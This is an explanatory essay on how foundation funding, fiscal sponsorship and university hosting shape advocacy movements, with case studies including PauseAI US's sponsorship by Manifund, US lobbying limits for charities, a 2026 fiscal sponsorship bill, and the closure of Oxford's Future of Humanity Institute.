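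The order of events counts against the idea that foundations manufactured the movement, but it is less helpful for deciding between McCarthy and Zald's account and Piven and Cloward's. Piven and Cloward would expect elites to start funding a movement after a disruption, since they think the money is meant to end the disruption. Testing that would require knowing whether the grants themselves reduced later protest. Black protest did decline in the late 1960s, but by then Congress had passed the main civil rights laws, the FBI was harassing activists and the movement had split over Black Power. Because these developments overlapped, a time series can't really isolate the effect of the grants.

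### Do radicals raise money for moderates?

Radicals can affect how much outsiders give to their more moderate allies. Herbert Haines called this a radical flank effect. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he allows that it can hurt moderates or help them. A militant group might discredit everyone who shares its cause, or it might make the others look reasonable.

Haines tested the idea on the civil rights movement, first in a 1984 article and then in a book. According to Morgan's review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990), Haines ranked seven organisations from the National Urban League, the most moderate, to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical, and compared their income from outside sources between 1952 and 1970. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957. SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), the next most radical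 group, generally lost income after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income.

Haines's data were poor. According to Morgan, 46 per cent of the outside income was estimated or missing. She also points out that Haines credited the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims with frightening officials into dealing with moderates, but left both out of his income figures.

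Even if the accounts were complete, there would be another possible explanation. McCarthy and Zald argued that total charitable giving grew in the 1960s and that movements received a share of the increase, so the Urban League might have become richer without any help from SNCC. But general growth does not explain why SNCC and CORE lost money. Some donors had evidently become choosier, and at least a few probably started giving to the moderates instead.

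Experiments can separate these explanations more cleanly. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had people read about two invented factions, one moderate and one more radical, within the animal rights movement in one experiment and the climate movement in another. Readers supported the moderate faction more when the radical one used extreme tactics, but not when it only made extreme demands. Since the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the tactics must have made the difference. But these readers had clear descriptions of both factions, while newspaper readers could not be expected to know one AI safety group from another when a man with some connection to PauseAI's Discord server attacked Sam Altman's house.

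### Co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick made "co-optation" a standard term with *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted rural development. The agency gave powerful local farming interests a say in its decisions to head off their opposition, and they then changed its policies. In Selznick's sense, an institution co-opts outsiders and may lose some control over its policies as a result. People who write about movements usually mean that the outside group softens or changes its aims to suit those it depends on.

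A patron can change what a movement does without asking for anything. McCarthy and Zald assume that an organisation acts as though survival were its main goal. They also expect a larger income to bring in more professional staff, whose salaries then depend on the next grant. A director who suspects that a foundation dislikes blockades can leave them out of the proposal, and no objection will be on record. In a 2016 review of research on movement funding (abstract on the University of Wisconsin–Madison list), Catherine Corrigall-Brown likewise warns that funders can steer movements towards less contentious action and more bureaucratic organisation.

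But a funder might also choose groups that were already moderate. The moderate part of the movement then grows, and the whole movement looks tamer even if nobody in it has changed their mind. There is quite a lot of evidence for this kind of selection. In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation preferred established organisations working in education and law, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Ford supported dozens of civil rights groups, but Greater Diversity News' *Funding a Social Movement* says that by far the largest grants went to two of them.

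American environmental groups had a similar experience. Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues found in *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* that foundation money favoured older groups and those that avoided protest. More than half of it went to the top 20 recipients, a third of which had been leading recipients for over fifty years. Environmental justice and other alternative approaches received a little over 5 per cent in 2000.

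Finding co-optation requires following the same group before and after it gets the money. Megan Ming Francis does this for the NAACP in *The Price of Civil Rights*. The NAACP's biggest funder in the early twentieth century was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Francis argues that the fund's influence helped move the NAACP's attention from lynching to education, and calls this "movement capture".

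The Garland Fund was not the only possible cause of the NAACP's shift towards education. In 1922 a Senate filibuster killed the anti-lynching bill that the NAACP had campaigned for, which might have persuaded its leaders to try something else. They still lobbied for another anti-lynching bill in the 1930s. The Forge, a magazine for organisers, notes that the new direction eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation. It concludes that organisers can bargain with funders instead of just taking or refusing their money. The NAACP may have achieved more through education than through another decade of fighting the Senate, but a black family threatened by a mob in 1930 would have had good reason to want the campaign against lynching to come first.

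Some critics think foundations intended this kind of result. Marshall (2015), in *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control*, argues that the major foundations promoted gradual reform to protect the wealthy interests on their boards. The pattern of grants fits that explanation, but it also fits ordinary caution. In 1967 Ford funded voter registration in Cleveland by CORE, one of the more radical groups in Haines's ranking. The city elected its first black mayor that autumn, and two years later Congress tightened the rules on foundations, partly in response. After that, a programme officer could have turned down similar groups out of caution, without any wish to control black politics.

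Tim Bartley describes a different kind of influence in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007). In the 1980s, rainforest campaigners organised boycotts of tropical timber. Several American foundations preferred certification, in which independent inspectors approve well-managed forests and shops sell the wood with a label. They coordinated their grants to build the organisations this required. The MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* page lists a $100,000 grant in 1992 to establish an international body to monitor certification. The Council held its founding assembly the next year, and MacArthur gave it $350,000 for strategic planning in 1996.

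In this case the money came after the boycotts but before the organisation. The foundations didn't have to pacify the militants. Rainforest Action Network kept protesting at Home Depot stores until 1999, when the company promised to favour certified wood. The protests had become a way to create customers for something the foundations had paid to build. Bartley's case study shows well how this happened, but it can't show what the boycotts would have achieved without certification.

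Something similar could happen with AI. If the big funders spend heavily on auditing standards for AI models, even a fairly militant group may find that "hire an independent auditor" is the easiest demand to win. The group could still call for a pause, but it might spend less and less time doing so.

### What happens to new firms with sponsors

Management researchers use "organisational sponsorship" mainly to mean help for new businesses. David Flynn wrote about it in the early 1990s, and much of the later work concerns incubators, which give start-ups cheap offices, advice and introductions. Buffering shields a firm from its surroundings, for example through subsidised rent. Bridging connects it with investors, customers and other outsiders. Erkko Autio and Heikki Rannikko (2016) added a third type, boosting, which builds up the firm's own capacity, in a study of a Finnish programme for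 young, innovative companies.

Sponsorship does not always improve a firm's chances of survival. Alejandro Amezcua and colleagues (2013), in *Organizational Sponsorship and Founding Environments*, studied firms in American incubators. A firm's survival depended on the kind of help it got and on how many other firms were starting up in the same area, and some combinations made survival less likely. Incubators and ambitious founders choose each other, so a comparison like this cannot rule out that the firms differed from the start.

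The distinction between buffering and bridging also applies to advocacy. A charity that does a campaign's bookkeeping is buffering it, and one that introduces the campaign to a senator's staff is bridging. Buffering is risky in both settings because a group that has never paid for its own accountant or insurance may not know what it costs to run until the sponsor leaves.

However, survival is a much worse measure of success for an advocacy group than for a firm. A café that is still open after five years has presumably found people who want its coffee, but an advocacy group can last just as long by dropping every demand its patron dislikes. A study that measured only survival would count this as successful sponsorship, while Piven and Cloward would use it as an example of what is wrong with patrons.

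### What naming the funder does to credibility

Outside backing can also change how people receive what a group says. McCarthy and Zald noticed that movements, like companies, advertise famous supporters to seem credible. They compared Robert Redford's work for the environmental movement to a celebrity endorsement of tights. A funder's name can make a group seem less credible if people think the funder has something to gain.

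In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The summaries varied at random in how rigorous the trial was and whether they named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder. Among the 269 doctors who replied, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52). The doctors marked down even rigorous trials when a company had funded them.

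Because the assignment was random, the funder's name probably caused the difference. It is less clear how far the result applies to advocates. Doctors have professional reasons to distrust drug companies, and the researchers asked them only what they would do with hypothetical drugs.

An experiment on political advertising is closer to advocacy. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), by Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler, compared attack adverts from a candidate with ones from an unknown outside group. The group's adverts worked better when viewers knew nothing about who had paid for them, but information about the donors reduced that advantage. A new AI safety group with an unfamiliar name may have the same advantage for a while, but if an AI company is paying for it, opponents have a strong reason to tell people.

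## How does a charity lend its legal status to an advocacy group?

Many new campaigns need an institution's legal status before they need its reputation. A foundation offers them a grant, or a supporter wants a tax deduction, but they have no charitable status. In the United States, they can apply for that status themselves, which often takes many months, or look for a charity to act as their fiscal sponsor.

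Stephanie Johnson of Madison, Wisconsin, took the second route. Her husband died in December 2023 after thirteen years with Parkinson's disease, and three months later she learned that she had it too. After hearing that four other people from their old neighbourhood also had it, she wanted the state to create a register of cases. According to Isthmus' *An alternative to the nonprofit model* (2026), she felt unable to set up a nonprofit on her own, so she partnered with the charity Embolden Wisconsin. Its director, Sara Finger, who had spent two decades in health advocacy, helped her time the introduction of a bill and schedule a press conference, while other sponsors only handle the money.

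### From agreement to exit

The founders and the charity first sign a written agreement. Mondaq's *You Might Not Need To Start A Nonprofit Corporation* describes a usual division of labour in which the project chooses its activities and keeps its own brand and web domain, while the sponsor keeps ultimate control over money and legal compliance. The project also has to serve the sponsor's charitable purpose, so a charity that exists to protect rivers can't take on an unrelated AI campaign.

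Donors then give to the sponsor and specify a project, but the gift legally belongs to the sponsor. If the sponsor merely passed on money meant for the group, the donor would get no deduction, and a foundation would in effect be funding a body without charitable status. The sponsor must therefore be free to withhold the money, for example if the group wants to spend it on a candidate's election. A sponsor that fails to supervise a project that breaks the rules can lose its own tax exemption (Northeastern University School of Law, 2025).

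Sponsors commonly charge 6 to 10 per cent of a project's income. Community Initiatives, a general sponsor in Oakland, takes 10 per cent of non-government money and requires a budget of at least $24,000 a year, according to Open Collective's *Fiscal Hosting Options*. A group with $200,000 of such income would pay it $20,000. A sponsor with a 5 per cent fee would take half that, but might not run a payroll. Most sponsors can't support themselves on their projects' fees, according to a consultant interviewed for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is On the Rise* (2023).

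If the sponsor runs the payroll, the project's organisers become the sponsor's employees. They can join its health insurance plan, and some sponsors also apply for work visas for them.

The sponsor keeps a separate account for each project but reports their combined finances to the government with its own. Its Form 990, the annual return that US charities have to make public, does not have to show how much any one project received. Some projects publish their income anyway, often because it helps them raise money. Others do not, so a sponsored campaign's finances can be harder to examine than those of an independent charity of the same size.

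Most agreements let either side end the arrangement. The remaining money then usually goes to the group's own new charity or to another sponsor, because the founders can't keep it. Some projects plan from the start to leave. Trails, a mental health programme for schools that began at the University of Michigan, joined the Tides Center, a large sponsor, while it built up its own management. By 2023 it had a budget of nearly $20 million and was preparing to leave. Its more than 80 staff were all technically employees of the Tides Center, so leaving would involve much more than moving its money.

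### Model A and Model C

*The Models*, a summary of the standard legal guide by Gregory Colvin and Stephanie Petit, describes six ways to arrange a sponsorship. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors considers two of them the most common. In Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. In Model C, the project is a separate entity that receives grants from the sponsor.

| | Model A | Model C |
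|---|---|---|
| Who owns the donated money? | The sponsor, which pays the project's bills | The sponsor, until it makes a grant to the group |
| Who employs the staff? | The sponsor | The group |
| Who is liable for debts and lawsuits? | Mainly the sponsor | Mainly the group |
| Who can end it? | Usually either side, but staff, contracts and money then need a new home | Usually either side, and the group keeps its staff and contracts |

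Model C is easier to get wrong. The group first applies to the sponsor, which vets it and signs a grant agreement with it. Nonprofit Law Blog warns that the group should not raise money for itself, because that would make the sponsor a conduit. Instead, people from the group ask for donations as authorised agents of the sponsor. In some states, this can require the group to register as a commercial fundraiser. The group must also report how it spent each grant. Sponsors rarely give it money for general support, because charity law does not otherwise bind it.

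For a campaign that holds marches, Model A offers more protection. The sponsor employs the staff and holds the insurance policy, so its insurance may cover an organiser if a bystander sues. Nonprofit Law Blog recommends making the project's steering committee an internal body of the sponsor, so that the committee's members have the same cover. But groups that hold marches may have the most trouble getting Model A, even though they need it most, because the sponsor has to accept the legal risk of every march. A cautious charity would probably prefer Model C, which leaves the campaign to buy its own insurance.

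Colvin and Petit's Model L is a partial compromise. The sponsor houses the project in a limited liability company that it wholly owns. The company is still part of the sponsor for tax purposes, and it can accept deductible gifts in its own name. Because it is a separate legal entity, someone who sues it can't normally reach the sponsor's other assets. This structure doesn't protect the sponsor's reputation, since a journalist who finds out who owns the company is unlikely to care about its legal form.

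### How much lobbying a sponsor can host

Section 501(h) of the US tax code lets most charities, but not churches or private foundations, opt into a spending limit on lobbying by filing a one-page form. The limit is 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its charitable purposes, plus 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million (IRS, *Measuring lobbying activity*). No more than a quarter of the limit can go towards grassroots lobbying (Political Law Briefing, 2026).

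Since a Model A project's lobbying uses up its sponsor's allowance, as Alliance for Justice's *Fiscal Sponsors and Advocacy* (2025) confirms, and the percentages fall as spending rises, the sponsor's projects get less between them than they would as separate charities. Suppose that a sponsor has twenty projects, each spending $200,000 a year, and no other spending. Its total is $4 million, and its limit is

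$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $125,000 = $350,000.

If each project were an independent charity, it could spend 20 per cent of $200,000, or $40,000, on lobbying, and the twenty together could spend $800,000. The limit on grassroots lobbying would be $87,500 in total under one sponsor and $200,000 in total for the separate charities.

However, this comparison assumes that all twenty projects want to lobby. A sponsor can give the unused allowance of projects that lobby less to those that lobby more, as the lawyer Nancy McGlamery explained in an article for the Fiscal Sponsor Directory. If nineteen projects run reading groups and one campaigns for an AI bill, the campaign could in principle spend its entire $200,000 on direct lobbying, five times the $40,000 it could spend alone. The sponsor's allowance is enough for eight projects to spend $40,000 each, but not nine. A lobbying group therefore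 has reason to ask a prospective sponsor what its other projects do and how it divides the allowance.

The tighter grassroots limit applies only to appeals to the general public. If an organisation asks its own members to contact legislators about a bill, this counts as direct lobbying (Alliance for Justice, 2021), so it can use its whole lobbying allowance for these requests. People who only follow a campaign on social media are unlikely to count as members. But a group that signs up people who pay dues or regularly volunteer can spend up to four times as much asking them to write to Congress as it could asking the public.

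The cap also applies only to money. In late 2024 PauseAI US planned to spend just under $300,000 a year. As an independent charity with that budget, it could spend nearly $60,000 on lobbying, of which nearly $15,000 could go to grassroots lobbying. It had been running workshops on Discord where its organising director, Felix De Simone, helped people email and call California legislators about SB 1047. If a hundred volunteers each spend an evening writing letters, their time doesn't count towards the cap under section 501(h), although De Simone's own hours do. A campaign like this could do a lot of lobbying before reaching its limit.

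A charity that exceeds the limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption if it exceeds the limit by more than 50 per cent over four years. In a Model A arrangement, the nineteen reading groups would then also lose charitable status because of a campaign they had no part in. A careful sponsor will ask for timesheets and may want to see mass emails before they go out.

Charities that do not choose the 501(h) limit must follow an older rule, which forbids them to make lobbying a "substantial part" of their activities. The tax code does not define "substantial", and McGlamery said that charities commonly keep lobbying below 5 per cent of their activity to be safe. Volunteers' efforts can count towards the total, and a charity can lose its exemption for a single year of excessive lobbying. It may also owe a tax of 5 per cent of its lobbying spending for that year, and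 the IRS can impose the same tax on managers who knew the likely consequences.

The Sierra Club lost its status in this way after it ran newspaper advertisements in 1966 against dams in the Grand Canyon. The IRS hand-delivered a letter the next day, and large donations stopped. David Brower, who then ran the club, recalled that small gifts multiplied and membership doubled to 78,000 within three years. He thought public anger at the IRS had probably helped stop the dams. But Brower had every reason to remember the episode as a victory, and the Grand Canyon was already famous, so an AI safety group with a few hundred members could not count on the same reaction.

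### How grants under Model C count

A Model C group is a separate entity and often not a charity, so its lobbying does not automatically become the sponsor's. The sponsor can fund the group without using up its own lobbying allowance as long as it makes what Treasury regulations call a "controlled grant". Under the definition in the IRS's *Exempt purpose expenditures*, the sponsor has to limit the grant to a specific project that furthers its own non-lobbying purposes and keep records showing that the money went there.

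The rules are much stricter for an unrestricted grant to a non-charity that lobbies. The sponsor must report the grant first as grassroots lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spent on grassroots lobbying, and then as direct lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spent on direct lobbying. Only the remainder is exempt from the lobbying limit.

For example, if a sponsor gives a campaign $50,000 with no conditions, and that year the campaign spends $15,000 on asking the public to call Congress and $20,000 on meetings with congressional staff, the sponsor has to count $15,000 as grassroots lobbying and $20,000 as direct lobbying. This is true even if the campaign paid for all of that lobbying with other people's donations. If the sponsor had restricted the $50,000 to a training course on AI risk and kept the receipts, it would have had no lobbying to report.

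A private foundation owes tax on money that it earmarks for lobbying. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, it owes no tax on a general support grant to a public charity, even if the charity later uses the money for lobbying. Most grants to sponsored projects are for one specific project, though, so the foundation also has to look at how much of that project's budget is for lobbying. A project that plans only to lobby will struggle to get foundation money through any sponsor.

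### Sponsors for AI safety projects

Several charities sponsor AI safety work, but most specialise in research or in helping new organisations start. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has sponsored Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative mainly helps university research groups with purchases and hiring. Ashgro specialises in AI safety and related projects. Some institutions have mainly sponsored groups connected to them. For example, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative has sponsored its student groups, and Effective Ventures has sponsored several large effective altruism organisations.

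Convergence Analysis, which researches AI governance, also hosts a few outside teams. It pays their salaries and expenses, files their returns and checks that the money goes to a charitable purpose. The projects it has hosted include Modeling Cooperation and Technologies for Pandemic Defense. It welcomes charitable work on AI safety, AI governance or existential risk, which could include public education. But it presents itself as a host for research projects and programmes, so a protest group would have to ask whether it qualifies.

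The SparkWell programme, run by the charity Anti Entropy, charges 7 per cent and expects its projects to become independent within two years. It has taken on AI Safety Brazil, which aims to help Brazil's government and civil society deal with AI. The Federation of American Scientists says it offers sponsorship to people with new projects in science and technology policy. The federation's name could help a project with officials who have never heard of the AI safety field.

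Manifund is the only one of these sponsors with a clear record of hosting a protest group. It runs a website where donors fund projects that people post, many of them related to AI safety. In late 2024 it charged a 5 per cent fee to groups with a formal sponsorship agreement, such as PauseAI US, and no platform fee to other recipients.

### PauseAI US and Manifund

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, left Rethink Priorities in 2023 to campaign for a pause in AI development. That July she posted a funding proposal on Manifund (2023), then began to worry that political advocacy was out of scope there and raised this with the staff. She argued for the proposal anyway. She wrote that people in AI safety were biased against political advocacy, and that several had told her they were afraid to annoy the AI companies, which might stop cooperating with them. She thought groups working quietly with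 companies needed someone outside to make louder demands, and she was in effect volunteering for that role, known as the radical flank.

Elmore began as an individual organiser. Donors who did not need a tax deduction gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each, and she received a grant in her own name. Foundation grants required more paperwork. She set up PauseAI US to become a 501(c)(3), with a separate 501(c)(4) called PauseAI US Action Fund, and found that the process could take more than a year and a half. In the meantime, she used Manifund as a fiscal sponsor so that she could apply to foundations. According to Elmore, Open Philanthropy would not fund the group for political reasons, and no sponsor could have changed that.

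By late 2024, Manifund was evidently willing to support advocacy. Its co-founder Austin Chen approved a fundraiser for PauseAI US and explained that Manifund and PauseAI US had signed an agreement under which every donation to the group was structured as a donation to Manifund's charity. The group wanted $150,000 to keep operating until mid-2025. It received twelve donations totaling exactly $100,000, which Elmore's team counted as more than a third of its needs for 2025.

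One of the twelve gifts was for $90,000. It probably came from Greg Colbourn, who gave one bitcoin, worth about that much in November 2024. Colbourn estimated that donating through Manifund let him give about 32 per cent more, because he avoided British capital gains tax. Manifund's fee on the whole $100,000 would have been $5,000, far less than Colbourn's tax saving. The fee does not appear in the fundraiser's public record. PauseAI US withdrew the full $100,000 in two instalments, so if Manifund charged the fee, it collected it separately.

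The arrangement looks like Model C, because PauseAI US was already a separate legal entity with three full-time employees of its own. One of them lobbied, so Manifund may have had to consider whether its grants counted toward its own lobbying limit. If PauseAI US applied for charitable status within 27 months of incorporating, the grants might not have counted, because the IRS usually backdates that status to the day of incorporation, and an ordinary grant from one charity to another does not count as lobbying.

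In December 2024 PauseAI US announced that it had its own 501(c)(3) status. It closed the Manifund fundraiser and moved to other platforms to save on fees. As Elmore wanted, the sponsorship had let the group, which many funders avoided, receive a large gift before the IRS finished with its application.

A notice later appeared on PauseAI US's Manifund profile saying that the group no longer worked with Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison. Ellison used to run Alameda Research, the trading firm linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and pleaded guilty to fraud after both collapsed in 2022. The one-sentence notice gives only PauseAI US's side. It doesn't mention what Ellison's job was or whether the two organisations had discussed it, so it isn't enough to judge whether Manifund's decision was reasonable.

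By then the sponsorship was over, and PauseAI US could leave Manifund without losing much more than a fundraising page. If it had objected to a hire in November 2024, it would have had to find another sponsor or go without tax-deductible gifts until the IRS replied. In a Model A arrangement, Elmore and her two colleagues would have been Manifund's employees. Sponsors worry that a protest group might damage their reputations, but a group can have the same worry about its sponsor, and it usually has fewer ways to leave the arrangement.

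### When the sponsor closes

A group can also lose its sponsor if the sponsor fails financially. In 2012 the International Humanities Center in Los Angeles collapsed because it had too little unrestricted money to cover its own costs. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, nearly 200 small organisations lost access to donations meant for their projects. Colvin, the co-author of the legal guide, said such failures are rare but catastrophic for the projects, and sometimes happen when a sponsor grows faster than its management.

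The donors had given for particular projects, and a charity is legally supposed to respect that. But a sponsor in trouble may already have spent the cash on its own rent and salaries, so the balance it records for a project may no longer exist as cash. California responded to the collapse by requiring sponsors to carry liability insurance. This might help a project with a good claim against its former sponsor, but a campaign that can't pay its organisers would still have to wait for the insurer.

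Many sponsors were growing rapidly when the Chronicle reported on the field in 2023. A survey of 100 sponsors, which together managed more than 12,000 projects and $2.6 billion, found that 28 per cent had stopped taking new projects at least temporarily, and most of those cited a lack of capacity. Refusals inconvenience founders, but they are probably a good sign in a sponsor, given how the International Humanities Center ended.

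The closure of Open Collective Foundation in 2024 was more orderly, but its projects still had to move. More than 200 of them asked for help finding a new sponsor from Open Collective, the separate organisation behind the fundraising platform they used. It published a list of charities willing to talk to them. Many served a particular region or cause, such as Detroit, ocean conservation or independent journalism. One, a disability justice fund, limited projects' lobbying to 2 per cent of their budgets. A campaign that spent 20 per cent on lobbying would have had to give up most of it to move there.

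The damage from a sponsor's closure depends partly on the model. A Model A project loses its employer, insurance and bank account on the same day, so it needs a new sponsor before the old one shuts. A Model C group keeps its staff and lease, and risks only the money that the sponsor has not yet granted. In either case, it makes sense for the group to read the sponsor's accounts before signing to see how much unrestricted money the sponsor has. The group should also ask for a clause on where the project's funds will go if the sponsor closes. Under Model C, it can request grants every month or two so that the sponsor holds less of its money.

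AI safety campaigners also have few willing sponsors. If Manifund closed, a research project could probably find another sponsor, but a group that pickets AI laboratories might have to spend months explaining its work to charities that had never considered sponsoring protests.

### The bill in Congress

The US government may soon ask sponsors to disclose much more. The House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) notes that neither the tax code nor Treasury regulations mention fiscal sponsorship. The practice rests on IRS guidance, private rulings and custom. The committee's main example of abuse is the Alliance for Global Justice, a charity that sponsored a group called Samidoun without having to name it on its Form 990. In October 2024 the Treasury designated Samidoun as a sham charity that raised money for a terrorist organisation.

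The House Ways and Means Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9721* (2026) would require sponsors to report each arrangement every year. The report would include the name of any organisation involved, the money made available, the activities it paid for, the start and end dates, and the person managing the arrangement for the sponsor. A charity that knowingly acted as a mere conduit would pay a tax of 20 per cent of the money, rising to 100 per cent if it failed to correct this. Individual managers could also owe tax, initially up to $10,000. The rules would apply to tax years beginning after 2027. The committee approved the bill by 23 votes to 15 on 22 July 2026, but it will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends.

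Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721* (2026) concludes that under the bill's definitions, the disclosure rules would probably cover Model A but not a properly run Model C. If so, the bill would oddly require the most information about projects the sponsor already runs itself, and less about grants to outsiders, which are closer to the case that worried the committee. Its author, who advises nonprofits, expects enormous costs for charities and thinks the bill is politically motivated. He may be quick to see the burden, but his reading of the definitions is hard to fault.

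ECFA's *Committee Advances Fiscal Sponsorship Reporting Bill* quotes another critic, Claudia Cummings of Philanthropy Roundtable, who predicts that small, law-abiding nonprofits would waste money on compliance while bad actors would evade the rules. ECFA, which accredits Christian charities, also reports that the Treasury plans to cover fiscal sponsorship in a revision of Form 990, so some disclosure could be required even without the bill.

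The bill would mainly affect AI safety campaigns by letting their opponents look up who sponsors them and how much money they get. In 2025, OpenAI had to send subpoenas to learn about the funding of some of its critics. Under the bill, a company's lawyers could find the name of a Model A group's sponsor on a public form, and a charity nervous about that might hesitate to take the group on. Donors and journalists could use the same form to check whether a grassroots campaign favoured by an AI company was really a project of a charity that the company funds.

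## What do universities and professional societies offer, and on what terms?

A university can give a new group rooms, a steady supply of students and a famous name. Far more members of Congress have heard of Harvard than of Manifund. In return, the university usually wants some control over hiring, fundraising and political activity. Professional societies offer less, but they can tell an employer or a court that a member who raised a safety concern was doing what the profession requires.

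### What a university gives and what it restricts

A student group mostly needs recognition, which is the university's formal permission to operate on campus. The Harvard Crimson reports that clubs without it can't use Harvard's established mailing lists, have a table at the club fair or book rooms through the College's system. They also can't get money from the student activities fund, which is supported by an optional $200 student fee. An AI safety group loses its experienced members to graduation every few years, so the chance to recruit at the club fair may matter more to it than the money.

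A university can also praise a group publicly. Georgia Tech published an article about its student AI safety group in which Tom Conte, an associate dean, credited the group with putting the university at the forefront of the debate about responsible AI. The group can show Conte's remark to a funder, and Georgia Tech gets some credit for taking the subject seriously. A doctoral student, Glenn Matlin, has recruited many undergraduates from the group for his research.

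Universities offer more to employees than to students. American universities are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, so they can hire a foreign researcher without entering the lottery that most employers face. Academic freedom also protects scholars who study or publish something unpopular. It would clearly cover a paper arguing for a pause in AI development, but it would be much less help to an academic arrested for blocking a laboratory's doors. Organisers whom the university does not employ get neither benefit.

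Recognition commits a university to very little. The Harvard College Dean of Students Office describes the student groups it recognises as independent and distinct from Harvard. Under its policy on social clubs, recognising a club does not mean adopting the club's goals. A recognised group therefore can't tell a senator that Harvard agrees with it. If someone sues the group, Harvard can cite these statements to help distance itself.

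The university can also withdraw its support. Amponsah and Kim report in *Harvard Reverses Palestine Solidarity Committee Suspension After 5 Months* that Harvard suspended the committee, a recognised undergraduate group, for breaking its protest rules. An AI safety club that occupied a building would risk suspension too. Elections are a bigger danger to the university itself, because most private American universities are 501(c)(3) charities and can't endorse candidates. Academics who sign open letters often list their university "for identification only", to avoid implying that it agrees.

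### The student groups at Harvard and MIT

The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) at Harvard and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) both started in 2022. AISST's *Our Mission* describes its aim as reducing catastrophic risks through research, education and "capacity building". *About MAIA* describes a club for people worried that AI could cause human extinction. Neither group exists mainly to campaign, although MAIA's entry in MIT's student group directory lists raising awareness of AI risk as part of its mission.

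MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), which accepts members from outside the university, says MIT recognises it. Its faculty advisor is Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

AISST had to wait longer for recognition. In October 2023 The Harvard Crimson (2023) corrected an article that had put "Harvard" in the group's name, noting that the group was not a recognised student group. The Dean of Students Office had stopped recognising new clubs for that academic year while it audited existing ones, after allegations that some had mismanaged their money. The audit eliminated more than 100 clubs and left 366, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard DSO Begins Approving New Student Organizations Following Year-Long Club Freeze*. AISST's leaders still hoped for recognition in March 2024, when Harvard Magazine (2024) wrote about them. By then the group had operated for about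 two years, and a donor was paying for its office.

A research centre can evidently give a student group some of the support that a student affairs office has not. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, helped AISST whether or not the College recognised it. The center's student handout, *Get Involved @ BKC* (2025), lists AISST alongside the centre's own laboratories and projects and directs students to the group's mailing list. Members of AISST also planned a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence with the centre, for which Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists a $140,000 grant in May 2025.

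The conference grant went to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a charity that acts as both groups' fiscal sponsor. Grantable's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program* describes the arrangement as Model A, in which the groups are legally part of CBAI. Grantable only lists funding opportunities, so the contracts may be more complicated. CBAI has also received two much larger grants for the groups. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023) records $612,470 for MAIA's operating costs and office space, and Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) records $1,170,000 for both groups' operating costs. Together they come to about three times PauseAI's entire budget since 2023.

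A student activities fund would not normally pay for anything on this scale, and a landlord would rather deal with a charity that has permanent staff than with a student club whose officers change every year or so. The groups therefore need CBAI to hold the money. They also need university recognition to find members, since CBAI can't get them a table at the MIT club fair.

Having both kinds of support also helps the student groups survive the loss of one. AISST rented an office while Harvard wasn't recognising new clubs, and MAIA could go back to meeting in classrooms if its grants ended. Most of this money came from Coefficient Giving, though, so CBAI gives the students independence from their universities but not much from that funder.

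### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford University, and its staff were university employees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted nineteen years. Its researchers helped make the risk of human extinction a respectable academic subject. They did not have to teach, and Bostrom tried to spare them most other university duties.

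FHI still had to deal with heavy paperwork while housed in the Faculty of Philosophy. Staff invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into their account. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* also describes a forecasting project that Jan Kulveit led during the first wave of COVID-19. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for a worldwide expansion, which never happened. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to spend it on outside software engineers.

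The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says in its closing statement that the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in late 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Academic freedom offers little protection against a decision like that. FHI's staff had always worked on temporary contracts, so the faculty did not have to dismiss anyone or object to anything they had published.

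Oxford has given a much shorter explanation. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI as a result, and it acknowledged the institute's "important contribution" to the field. Bostrom says the university told him that it did not have the capacity to manage FHI. In January 2023 a racist email he had written in 1996 became public, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. That August it concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom asked whether the email was the reason for the closure, and says he was told that it played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him.

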